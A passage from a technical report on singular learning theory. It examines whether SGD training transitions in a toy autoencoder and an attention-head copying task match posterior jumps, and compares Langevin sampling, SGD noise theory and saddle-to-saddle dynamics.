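In both sets, the loss curves flattened at values that matched the catalogued critical points. Many of these points were incomplete squares. The paper labels a square with a plus for each feature outside the square for which the network always outputs 1/12, and a minus for each corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. In the table below, "corners" are the features that the network reproduces. The values in the last column come from solving the same kind of equation as before, using the full squared error and the paper's prior constants.

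| Transition | Corners | Guesses | Loss | LLC | Posterior tie at $n \approx$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++---} \to 4^{+--}$ | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| $4^{+--} \to 4^{-}$ | 2 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| $4^{+---} \to 4^{--}$ | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| $4^{++--} \to 4^{+-}$ | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
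| $4^{+-} \to 4$ | 3 → 4 | 1 → 0 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 220 |
| $4^{++-} \to 4^{+}$ | 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| $4^{+} \to 5$ | 4 → 5 | 1 → 0 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 240 |
| $5 \to 5^{+}$ | 5 → 5 | 0 → 1 | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,590 |

The loss fell and the LLC rose in all eight. The LLCs of 7 and 8.5 are exact. The others are estimates, for which Chen and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each group of similar solutions. During training they couldn't know which solution a run would visit next, so they kept the sampler settings fixed. Some of the estimates made during training were negative because the sampler reached lower losses nearby, but Chen and colleagues report that the ordering was still correct.

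In the first seven transitions, a feature whose output had been a positive constant became a corner, and the number of silent features stayed the same. We would expect this from the ReLU. If a feature's output is zero for every input, a small change to its bias leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for that bias is zero and SGD doesn't change it. A feature with a small positive bias still has a gradient and can grow into a corner.

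This probably also explains why Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon. At the pentagon, the sixth feature is usually silent, and the loss nearby is exactly flat in the three directions SGD would have to move. These flat directions give the pentagon its low LLC, which increases its posterior probability at small $n$, but they also leave SGD with no slope to follow towards the hexagon. Chen and colleagues add that SGD may still make the transition, with a low probability per step.

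Only the last transition in the table makes a silent feature active again, which requires that feature's bias to cross zero. The sixth feature would then be active and could in principle become the sixth corner, but the paper reports no such transition either.

### Testing the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

For the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis to hold here, each transition in the table needs a posterior jump between the same two regions. Chen and colleagues' definition requires only that the second region go from less probable to more probable than the first as $n$ grows, even if neither is the most probable region overall.

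This makes the hypothesis fairly easy to satisfy. SGD transitions lower the loss, so if the constants are equal, a rise in the LLC is enough for a matching jump in the posterior. A training transition to a lower LLC would have counted against the hypothesis, but none was found.

After including the prior's contribution, Chen and colleagues judged that six of the eight transitions probably have a matching posterior jump. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, $4^{++---} \to 4^{+--}$ and $4^{+---} \to 4^{--}$. In both, the estimated LLC rises by much less than the standard deviation of the estimates. The ties would also come at about 23 and 14 examples, too few to give much reason to trust a formula for large $n$.

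A second test is whether a run passes through regions in the order in which the posterior would favour them. If it does, the ties should come at increasing values of $n$, and they do in all three sequences with more than one transition. In the longest sequence, from $4^{++-}$ to $5^{+}$, the ties are at about $n = 190$, 240 and 1,590. This is better evidence for the training-time claim than the rise in LLC alone, but the first two values are too close together to be sure of their order.

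The exact numbers are also uncertain. The critical sample size of 380 mentioned earlier for $4^{+} \to 5$ comes from Chen and colleagues' worked example, which uses an LLC gap of 2. With their estimated LLC for $4^{+}$, the gap is 1.24 and the critical sample size is about 240. Watanabe's formula also does not strictly apply at the squares, because the loss is not analytic there, and seven of the eight transitions start from some version of a square.

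The largest gap in the evidence is that sampling and training mostly cover different jumps. Seven of the ties are below 400 examples, where posterior samples could not be sorted reliably. The eighth is above the range of roughly 200 to 1,000 examples that the main comparison covers. The antecedents of the training transitions are therefore predictions from the formula. In the six-feature network, sampling clearly confirmed only the jump from pentagon to hexagon, which never appeared in training.

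The hypothesis allows for this, but to forecast training from the posterior, we would need to know which jumps SGD will make.

### The choice of starting points

Both sets of runs had unusual starting points. The first set started near a square, so the experiment doesn't show how often runs from ordinary random weights would visit these polygons. The second set started in regions that have high posterior probability at $n = 100$, then trained on ten times as much data. This partly builds in the pattern that the training-time claim predicts, since the starting points already have the high losses and low LLCs typical of small $n$.

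The experiments are more informative about what can happen after a run reaches one of these regions. The same polygons account for the plateaus in training and the clusters in the posterior samples, and SGD moved between them in directions that the free energy formula allows. However, a feature-by-feature account of learning would predict much the same pattern without referring to a posterior, because each time a guess becomes a corner, the loss falls and the network needs more precise weights, so the LLC tends to rise.

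The data-size claim remains largely untested in this network, because Chen and colleagues always used 1,000 training examples. At that size, most posterior samples were hexagons, but the transitions they saw ended in squares or pentagons. Runs from other starting points might have reached the hexagon more often.

The transition $5 \to 5^{+}$ is hard to reconcile with any simple link between training and the posterior. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives the plain pentagon about 30 times the probability of the pentagon with a positive bias, and the plain pentagon was also more common in the posterior samples. SGD nevertheless moved from the more probable region to the less probable one. To fit this into the training-time claim, we would have to match a late stage of training to a posterior with at least 1,590 examples, although the network was trained on only 1,000.

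The experiments also don't give a rule for converting training steps into examples. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to use changes in free energy to predict the waiting time between transitions, but the results from 60 runs of this toy model were inconclusive.

Later experiments suggest that the step size affects which polygons training reaches. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis report reproducing Chen and colleagues' results and then training 4,000 variants of the network, half from noisy squares and half from a hexagon. When nearly all the features in each input were zero, the hexagon had the lowest loss, but runs that started from a square seldom found it. Many of those runs ended with one or more silent features, which seemed to be the main reason for their higher losses.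 Hexagons were more common in a few extra runs with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005.

The inputs were all zeros and ones rather than graded strengths, so the losses and the best hexagon differ from those in the original model. The evidence for the effect of step size also comes from only a few runs. If the effect is real, we could not predict which polygon a run will reach from the posterior alone, because the posterior is the same for every step size.

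## An attention head whose data threshold was predicted in advance

Lavie and colleagues studied a network with about 100 million weights, compared with 18 in the toy autoencoder. They could still calculate the larger network's posterior because that network is extremely wide and its task is extremely simple. This calculation gave them a critical sample size without using any results from trained networks. They then compared the predicted sample size with results from networks trained in the ordinary way.

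### Copying the previous token

An attention layer combines information from different positions in a sequence. It computes a score for each pair of positions, and the scores determine how much of one position's content goes into the output at the other. For a sequence of 25 tokens, these amounts form a 25-by-25 table called the attention pattern. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the layer exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total, so each row adds up to one. Linear attention, a simplification popular with theorists, uses the scores directly, so a row can add up to anything, including zero.

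In the copy task, each sequence has 25 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. At every position, the network has to output the token one place earlier (the first position wraps around to the last). The ideal attention pattern puts all the weight in each row on the previous position.

Copying matters because it is the first half of an induction head, a mechanism that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found forming abruptly during language-model training. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that this takes two attention layers because "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" have no information in common at first. The first layer copies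 "Ada" into the position of "Lovelace", and the second layer finds that position by matching the copy with the second "Ada". Lavie and colleagues modelled only the first layer.

### From 100 million weights to two numbers

Many settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern. For each pattern, Lavie and colleagues added up the posterior weight of all the settings that produce it, which physicists call integrating out the weights. Gaussian priors and an infinitely wide network make these sums tractable. The negative logarithm of each sum acts as the pattern's free energy, which is lowest for the most probable pattern.

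That landscape still has 625 dimensions, one for each entry in the table. But the tokens are random and interchangeable, and a symmetry argument singles out two patterns:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Here $G$ is the attention pattern, $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf{1}$ is a table of ones, and $G^*$ has a one at the previous position in each row and zeros elsewhere. So $c_1$ measures uniform attention and $c_G$ measures copying. Lavie and colleagues found that these two numbers accounted for nearly all of the attention pattern in their trained networks, and for over 80% of it in samples from the linear-attention posterior once attention had begun to contribute.

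With softmax, each row must add up to one, so $c_G$ determines $c_1$ and only one number remains. A convenient choice is $s$, the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds the others. Its share of the attention is then $e^s/(e^s + L - 1)$, and the landscape is approximately

$$S(s) = \frac{\chi L}{2}\left[\frac{s^2}{g} - \frac{P}{L\bar\sigma^2}\,R(s)\right].$$

$P$ is the number of training sequences, $g$ sets the width of the prior on the attention weights, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is a scaled noise level. The function $R$ measures how much the attention pattern lets the network reduce its error. It also depends weakly on $P$.

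The first term penalizes copying, since a large $s$ requires large weights, which the prior makes improbable. The second term favors copying, and does so more strongly as the data grows. The factor $\chi$ both narrows the prior and reduces the noise, which sharpens the whole posterior. In the experiments $\chi L/2$ was 375, so a difference of 0.01 inside the brackets made one pattern about 40 times as probable as another.

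When $\chi$ is large, the terms that count volume are negligible, so the theory needs no LLC. The posterior favors other solutions over copying at small $P$ because the prior penalizes large weights. In Watanabe's formula, by contrast, the posterior can favor a region at small $n$ because it is broad.

### Jumping and sliding

Physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition, and the shape of the landscape determines which one occurs. Suppose the height at $m$ is $qm^2 + m^4$, where $q$ falls as data accumulate. While $q$ is positive, the only valley is at $m=0$. When $q$ turns negative, that point becomes a hump and the lowest points move outwards on both sides, to $\pm 0.1$ at $q=-0.02$ and $\pm 0.5$ at $q=-0.5$. This is a second-order transition, in which $m$ starts to change at a definite value of $q$, here $q=0$, but changes continuously.

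Now suppose the height is $qm^2 - 2m^4 + m^6$. For $q$ a little above 1, there are already valleys near $m=\pm 1$, but the one at zero is deeper. At $q=1$ all three are equally deep, and for smaller $q$ the lowest points are near $\pm 1$. In this first-order transition, the best value of $m$ jumps from 0 to $\pm 1$ without passing through the values in between. The valley at zero doesn't disappear until $q$ reaches 0, so a procedure that only moves downhill could stay there long after zero has stopped being the lowest point.

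A first-order transition is what this report has so far called a posterior jump. In a second-order transition, the most probable solution moves continuously instead of jumping. Both kinds are perfectly sharp only in an infinite system, which here means the limit as $\chi L$ goes to infinity.

Softmax attention has a first-order transition because a token's share grows exponentially with its score at first, while the penalty grows only as the square of the score. With 25 tokens, uniform attention gives each one 4%. Raising the previous token's score $s$ to 1 increases its share to only 10%, which hardly justifies the penalty. At $s=3.2$ the share is about half. A small improvement in attention may therefore not justify its penalty even when a large one does, which creates two minima separated by a barrier.

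The same reasoning explains how the threshold depends on length. To compete with $L-1$ other tokens, the previous token needs a score advantage of about $\ln L$, which carries a penalty of order $\ln^2 L$. The benefit is proportional to $P/L$, so it balances the penalty when $P$ is of order $L\ln^2 L$.

With linear attention, the attention pattern can start at zero. Flipping the signs of both the attention pattern and the output weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so the landscape is symmetric, as in the first example. Uniform attention appears first, in a second-order transition, and lets the network use the overall frequencies of the tokens in a sequence. Copying then gradually replaces it. Lavie and colleagues call this change a crossover because the first transition has already broken the symmetry, leaving no other symmetry to break.

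### Predicted and measured thresholds

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800 sequences. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, for up to 2,000 passes over the data, stopping early if 100 passes brought no improvement. They then continued with Langevin sampling, which approximately samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough.

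| Attention | Change | Predicted sequences | Observed sequences | Growth of threshold, $V$ = vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uniform attention appears | 23 | Just above 20 | $V^2$ |
| Linear | Copying gradually takes over | 322 | Uniform attention declines from about 400 | $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ |
| Softmax | Jump to copying | 250 to 300 | About 300 | $L\ln^2 L$ |

For softmax, the figure of 250 comes from an approximation for long sequences, while the plotted landscape has a tie near 300. When Lavie and colleagues also varied the sequence length and the vocabulary size, the sharp drop in loss followed the predicted boundary. This agreement is more persuasive than one matching number, because a constant that happened to fit could not easily produce the right dependence on both.

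The paper puts the first linear threshold at about 23 sequences in its discussion of the landscape, but at about 100 in its summary of the experiments. The published formula gives 23 when $L=25$, $V=5$, $\bar\sigma^2=1.2$ and the prior scales are 1, and the same settings reproduce the crossover value of 322. In an appendix, the paper reports that the attention pattern departs from zero at around 20. So 23 appears to be the prediction, and 100 is probably a slip or a point at which uniform attention is already well established. The experiments can't locate the onset very precisely, because the next size tested after 20 was 60.

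The softmax jump is also only partial. In the solution to the approximate landscape with these settings, the previous token's share of the attention rises from about 6% to nearly 20% at the tie, and reaches about 36% at 800 sequences. This fits the measured patterns, in which copying is only beginning to appear at 300 sequences and is clear at 800. The network can still predict well with these shares because its output weights can amplify the difference between the previous token and the rest.

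Lavie and colleagues say that softmax attention needs less data than linear attention by a factor of about $\sqrt{LV}$, ignoring logarithms. In their experiments that factor is 11, but the ignored logarithmic factor, $\ln^2 25$, is 10.4 and cancels most of the advantage. Both kinds of attention began copying at a few hundred training sequences.

### The runs that got stuck

With linear attention, the Adam runs ended in two clusters, one with a higher loss. Lavie and colleagues kept only the runs in the lower-loss cluster, which had reached the global minimum. They selected runs by loss, without checking whether the attention pattern agreed with the theory. With softmax attention, every run reached the global minimum, so they discarded none.

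The filter removes the cases in which training and the posterior disagree, although it is reasonable for checking the theory's description of the best solution. If four runs out of ten got stuck at some dataset size, the reported average would cover only the other six, and someone training one network would have a 40% chance of a result that the plot doesn't show. The filtered results therefore cannot support the distribution claim, and for linear attention they support the data-size claim only for successful runs.

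An appendix to the paper explains why the filter is necessary. As $\chi$ grows, the noise in Langevin sampling shrinks while the pull towards small weights stays the same, so in the limit the sampler becomes gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But where it ends up depends on the order of the limits. If the sampler runs forever at a fixed noise level and the noise then goes to zero, it ends in the deepest valley. If the noise goes to zero first, a run can stay in a shallower valley forever. According to the appendix, agreement between Adam and the theory "relies on" removing such runs.

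The same argument makes the agreement less surprising. In this limit, the most probable attention pattern is the one that minimises the error plus a penalty on large weights, which is also the objective of training with weight decay. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the wide-network calculation finds the right minimum, but weaker evidence about whether training behaves like Bayesian updating when volume matters.

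The Langevin sampling is also not an entirely independent check. All of it started where Adam had stopped, so its close agreement with Adam could also mean that the sampler never left the basin where it started.

The unfiltered softmax runs are the best evidence so far for the data-size claim, because the trained networks switched to a different kind of solution close to where the posterior jumps. But this was an easy case. Numerically, uniform attention and copying tie in the approximate landscape at about 280 sequences, and the uniform valley disappears at around 300. Beyond 300, a run can go downhill all the way from uniform attention to copying. The tested sizes were 275, 300 and then 400, which are too widely spaced to distinguish a network that follows the posterior from one that moves downhill from its starting point.

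A wider gap between those two points would make a better test. In an earlier model of a single attention layer, Cui, Behrens and colleagues found that the global minimum switches from attention based on position to attention based on meaning as the dataset grows (*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, 2024). Both solutions can be local minima at the same dataset size, so training could end in either.

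### A threshold in data is not a time in training

Each point in these experiments is a different network at the end of its training, so the results don't test the claim about what happens during training. Lavie and colleagues plotted the paths of some linear-attention runs across the landscape, but the paths don't follow its slope, because training changes the attention pattern only indirectly, through the weights. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) say in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* that their closely related theory describes only networks after training.

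Muşat and colleagues studied the course of training in a simplified two-layer network that has to complete an induction task with $N$ pairs of items and labels. They averaged the loss over all possible data, so there was no dataset size to vary. They proved that when only the three essential parameters are trained, the output weights develop first, after a time proportional to $N$. The second layer's attention follows after a time of order $N^2$, and the first layer's copying comes last, also at order $N^2$. Doubling the context therefore roughly quadruples the training time. In the softmax theory of Lavie and colleagues, going from 25 to 50 tokens multiplies the data threshold by about 2.8. The tasks and networks differ, so the two rates need not agree, but the data threshold can't be used as a measure of training time.

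*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) proposes an explanation for sudden learning that doesn't involve a posterior. In this account, training starts slowly when only a few tokens matter, because nearly uniform attention gives those tokens very little weight, and it speeds up as their weight grows. The small initial attention weight that creates a ridge in the Bayesian landscape can therefore delay training even if there is no ridge to cross.

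This distinction affects what the results imply for monitoring. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning, whereas growing fluctuations precede a second-order one. In their setup, those fluctuations would appear across networks trained on larger and larger datasets. The theory doesn't address whether a developer could see a warning during a single run.

### How much of a language model this covers

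The network has one layer and one attention head, and it receives the correct answer at every position. In a language model, a copying head improves predictions only if a later layer uses the copies, so its benefit depends on what else the network has learned. Lavie and colleagues outline an extension to several layers but leave open whether a second layer would change the type of transition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism behind induction also becomes more complex in larger models.

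Real text would change the calculation too, because the symmetry argument relies on tokens that are random and equally common. The theory also assumes that the network's width is much larger than the sequence length. The experiments used a width of 10,000 and sequences of 25 tokens.

Another approximation replaces the actual dataset with an average over all possible data, which requires the noise level to be much larger than the squared error on a sequence. This condition was only loosely met, since the noise level was 30 and a network that gives all five tokens equal weight has an error of 20 per sequence. The predictions were still fairly accurate. The strong noise also means the theory describes heavily regularised networks, and Lavie and colleagues leave weak regularisation to future work.

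## What theory says noisy gradient descent does

The Langevin sampler that Lavie and colleagues ran after Adam adds random noise to each gradient step. SGD's steps are already noisy because each batch is chosen at random. If the two kinds of noise had the same effect, a long enough SGD run would also sample from the posterior.

### Why Langevin sampling reaches the posterior

Take a model with one weight $w$, and let $U(w) = nL_n(w) - \log\varphi(w)$, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$. Each Langevin step changes the weight to

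$$w - \epsilon\, U'(w) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is a fresh draw from a bell curve of width 1.

Now imagine a crowd of copies of the model, each with its own noise, and let $p(w)$ be their density. The slope moves copies downhill, which produces a flow of $-U'(w)\,p(w)$ past the point $w$. The noise moves copies in both directions at random. Since more copies leave a crowded spot than a sparse one, the result is a flow of $-p'(w)$ towards lower density. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

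$$U'(w)\,p(w) + p'(w) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p(w) \propto e^{-U(w)}.$$

This is the posterior. The same argument works for any number of weights, as long as the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. If the noise had $T$ times the variance, the density would settle at $e^{-U/T}$, which is roughly the posterior for $n/T$ examples.

The result is exact only for infinitely small steps. If $U$ is quadratic with curvature $h$, a step size $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon h = 0.2$ makes the variance 11% too large. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that Langevin sampling with finite steps generally overestimates the posterior's spread, partly because the batches add their own noise.

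### What SGD changes

SGD's noise is stronger in some places and directions than in others. Suppose the loss is constant along a stretch of weight space, but the noise has twice the variance in the left half as in the right. With a flat prior, the posterior gives the two halves equal probability, but SGD spends two thirds of its time in the right half because the weights leave a region sooner when its noise is stronger.

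SGD's noise can also be zero for some weights. In the toy autoencoder, this happens at the pentagon for the three weights of the inactive sixth feature, and SGD never moves them. Langevin noise would keep perturbing these weights and could eventually make the feature active again. Langevin sampling could therefore make the posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon, even if SGD never does.

When the noise is uneven across several directions, the weights may circulate around a critical point instead of settling into equilibrium. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues list this as one way SGD departs from Bayesian inference in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026).

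### Sampling inside a single bowl

Mandt and colleagues found conditions under which SGD with a constant step size does approximate a posterior. Take one weight whose loss near the minimum is $aw^2/2$, and let $c$ be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With step size $\eta$ and batches of $S$ examples, the weight ends up fluctuating around the minimum with variance $\eta c/(2aS)$. The posterior for $n$ examples has variance $1/(na)$ if we ignore the prior. The two are equal when

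$$n = \frac{2S}{\eta c}.$$

With $c=1$, batches of 20 and a step size of 0.04, SGD samples from the posterior for 1,000 examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

This formula converts a training setting into a number of examples, a conversion the training-time claim otherwise lacks. Halving the step size doubles the effective number of examples, so a run with a slowly falling step size would follow the posterior through larger and larger datasets. But at a constant step size the effective number stays the same however long the run lasts, so any stages in such a run would need another explanation.

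A single step size also can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose there are two directions, with gradient noise variances of 1.9 and 0.1. At the step size that Mandt and colleagues derive as the best compromise, SGD has 1.9 times the posterior's variance in the first direction and a tenth of it in the second. They show that multiplying each step by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance makes the match exact. In this example, that means dividing the step in each direction by that direction's noise variance, up to a constant factor.

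Adam partly corrects the mismatch between the two directions, since it divides each weight's step by roughly the square root of that weight's recent mean squared gradient. In the example, this would reduce the mismatch from a factor of 19 to about 4.4. Adam also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Mandt and colleagues found that adding momentum to SGD changes the size of the fluctuations but not their shape.

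The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise follows a bell curve.
- Its covariance is the same throughout the region that SGD explores.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues compared the predicted fluctuations with SGD runs on linear regression and found a close match. They are more cautious about the early part of training, when SGD is still searching for a minimum and most training transitions happen. The assumptions often fail in that phase, and they write that it is "hard to say anything general" about it.

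Neural networks also violate the fourth assumption, because $a$ is zero in the flat directions around their degenerate minima, which makes the variance formula fail. In the two-weight network that learns $y=6x$, for example, the posterior spreads along the curve $ab=6$ as far as the prior allows. If the data are exact, every example has zero gradient on the curve, so SGD stops at the first point it reaches there. If the labels are noisy, each example pushes the weights across the curve but not along it. Langevin noise pushes them both across and along the curve, so they explore all of it. *Almost Bayesian* tries to correct the posterior for such differences.

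### Barriers between regions

A jump in the posterior depends only on the free energies of the two regions, but how the weights move during noisy gradient descent also depends on the loss between those regions.

Suppose that every path between the invented regions A and B, with losses of 0.10 and 0.08, crosses a ridge where the loss is 0.11. For Langevin sampling at the posterior's own noise level, the waiting time to cross from A to B grows like $e^{n\Delta L}$, where $\Delta L$ is the height of the ridge above A, here 0.01. At 1,042 examples, where A and B are equally probable under the posterior, this factor is about 34,000. At 2,000 examples, where B is 29 million times as probable as A, it is 490 million. More data therefore makes B more probable but also harder to reach from A. This is probably why the chains in the toy autoencoder stopped moving between polygons at 4,000 examples.

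For SGD, the step size and the gradient noise set the waiting time. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved that the expected number of steps to reach the global minimum grows like $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ depends on the loss surface and the noise. If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere and one barrier of height $\Delta L$ dominates, the number of steps is roughly

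$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

If this factor is 150 at one step size, it is about 22,000 at half that step size and 490 million at a quarter of it.

They tested the prediction on a function of two variables with three valleys. For each of several step sizes, they started 500 runs near the middle valley and counted the steps each took to reach the deepest one. The average grew exponentially with $1/\eta$, at close to the predicted rate. The time some runs spent trapped in the third valley, on the opposite side from the deepest one, dominated the average. The easiest route to the best solution is therefore a poor predictor of the average training time, because a few runs may get trapped elsewhere first.

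Without inferior valleys, the time no longer grows exponentially. So whether a network will miss a posterior jump depends on whether real loss surfaces have such valleys, and the theorem does not establish whether they do.

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) proved that, in the long run, SGD visits each group of connected critical points with a probability of roughly $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, where $E_i$ is an energy that depends on the loss and the noise. If the noise is uniform, the energy is proportional to the loss, and $2/(\eta\sigma^2)$ plays the role of $n$, as in the single bowl. If the noise isn't uniform, the region that SGD visits most may not be the one with the lowest loss.

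The theorem is too coarse to determine whether SGD makes the same jumps as the posterior. It describes the limit of small step sizes, where differences in energy outweigh everything else. A posterior jump happens where the loss and breadth of two regions balance, but a region's breadth contributes only about $\lambda\log(1/\eta)$ to the exponent, which is within the theorem's margin of error. Both papers also assume that the noise never vanishes in any direction, and the pentagon and the two-weight network violate that assumption.

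Raginsky and colleagues proved that Langevin sampling converges to its target distribution even when the loss has several valleys, as Azizian and colleagues recount. The bounds in that proof are useless for SGD, because the errors from finite steps build up faster than the process converges.

### Larsson's theorem

The results so far explain little about how degeneracy affects the path of a training run. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies Langevin dynamics that starts where the loss is already zero. A large number $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, which keeps the weights very close to the set of perfect solutions but lets them drift along it.

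Suppose the loss is $x_1^4x_2^2$, which is zero on both axes. The loss rises like $x_2^2$ on either side of the $x_1$-axis, so the LLC there is 1/2. It rises like $x_1^4$ on either side of the $x_2$-axis, so the LLC there is 1/4 and the $x_2$-axis is more degenerate.

A particle starts on the $x_1$-axis, away from the origin. Noise keeps knocking it slightly off the axis, where the loss slopes down towards both the axis and the origin. The slope along the axis is $4x_1^3x_2^2$, and the average of $x_2^2$ is $1/(2\beta x_1^4)$. Multiplying their product by $\beta$ gives an average drift of $2/x_1$ towards the origin. The drift gets stronger as the particle gets closer, and a particle starting at $x_1=1$ takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin.

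At the origin, the particle moves onto the $x_2$-axis. If $\beta$ is 100 million, the low-loss channel around the $x_2$-axis is about a hundred times as wide as the one around the $x_1$-axis (measured one unit from the origin), so the particle is unlikely to move back to the $x_1$-axis. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, it never does. It wanders up and down the $x_2$-axis, passing through the origin without leaving the axis.

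Larsson's theorem extends this to any non-negative analytic loss. It divides the zero-loss set into pieces, each with a constant LLC and multiplicity, and identifies a limiting random motion on each piece. These motions suggest that the weights move only to more degenerate pieces and finish in the most degenerate one they can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

This agrees with the posterior, which puts more weight on the region with the lower LLC when two regions have equal loss. But this change differs from a typical posterior jump, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. The theorem could explain why a network simplifies after fitting its data, but it doesn't explain the transitions in the toy autoencoder.

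Larsson acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that the full process converges to the limiting motion, or that the motions on different pieces can be joined into a single path. The theorem requires uniform noise and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It also keeps the dataset fixed and lets the step size shrink, whereas Watanabe's theory lets the dataset grow. Larsson leaves the connection between the two limits as an open problem.

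Earlier work by Li and colleagues, which Larsson discusses, by contrast allows realistic SGD noise, but only if the minima form a smooth surface and the loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl in all the remaining directions. No theorem yet covers both realistic noise and fully degenerate minima.

The drift is also slow. In Larsson's scaling, one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta^2$ steps of SGD, or a million steps at a step size of 0.001.

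### Stages without a posterior

A rival account explains stages in training without appealing to noise. A saddle is a critical point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass. Weights slow down near a saddle and then speed up as they leave along a downhill direction, so the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a drop. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that networks with very small initial weights visit a series of saddles in this way.

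The two-weight network is the simplest example. Let it learn $y=sx$ by gradient descent with very small steps, starting from two equal small weights. Its product $w=ab$ then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s-w).$$

The point $a=b=0$ is a saddle. Near it, $w$ is tiny and grows slowly. It grows fastest at $w=s/2$ and stops growing at $w=s$. If $w$ starts at $w_0$, it reaches $s/2$ after time $\ln(s/w_0-1)/(2s)$.

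A larger linear network learns a matrix made up of separate input-output patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Corlouer and colleagues describe how, under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in a two-layer network follows its own copy of the equation above, with its singular value as $s$. The network learns stronger patterns first, and each plateau is a saddle where it has learned some patterns and not others.

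Corlouer and colleagues added SGD's noise to this picture. For networks with aligned and balanced weights, they found that the noise along each pattern is greatest partway through learning it, at $w=s/2$ in a two-layer network. The noise is close to zero at the start and, if the labels are exact, returns to zero at the end, so it is weakest on the plateaus. With exact labels, the stationary distribution is a single point at $w=s$, without the spread a posterior would have.

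In their experiments with a six-layer network, SGD learned five patterns in the same order as gradient descent without noise, but more slowly. They conclude that the noise carries information about the stage of learning without changing the sequence of saddles. Their theory is much less reliable on timing. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the patterns, while a simulation of the theory's equation took 30.

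Whether noise matters more in other networks is unsettled. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues, who trained image networks and transformers on fresh data and switched from high to low noise partway through. These networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. But in another simplified linear network, Pesme and colleagues showed that noise favours solutions with fewer active weights.

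The saddle account also has limits. Jacot and colleagues proved only the part of their conjecture about the path between the first two saddles. They also found that a wide network with larger initial weights starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. Abbe and colleagues' staircase shows that similar stages occur in some nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists several such cases but notes that a proof for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, remains an open problem.

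### Telling the accounts apart

Both accounts predict that complexity rises as the loss falls. Chen and colleagues recognise this overlap and suggest that the free energy trade-off might explain the rising complexity that others had found in deep linear networks. But the equation for $w$ contains neither noise nor a dataset size. It describes training on the average loss over all possible data, for which the posterior would already be at the full solution, so the trade-off can't cause the stages there.

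Watanabe's formula also doesn't strictly apply at a saddle, because it assumes that the lowest loss in the region is at $w^*$, and a saddle always has lower losses next to it. This may not matter at small $n$, because there is too little data to distinguish the saddle from its surroundings.

Theory that doesn't use the LLC also predicts that complexity rises with more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complicated rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. This predicts that networks will switch from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the dataset grows. In the paper's benchmark, trained networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The compression account is closely related to the Bayesian one, so the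 experiment supports the general claim that complexity rises with data, but it doesn't show that degeneracy determines the dataset sizes at which networks switch.

Timing is a better test than order. In the linear network, learning a pattern of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2/2$. Suppose that each pattern also raises the LLC by 5 and that the label noise has variance 1. We can then compare the time at which gradient descent has half learned each pattern with the number of examples at which the posterior would include it:

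| Singular value | Training time, $w_0 = 0.001$ | Training time, $w_0 = 0.000001$ | Examples at the posterior tie |
|---|---|---|---|
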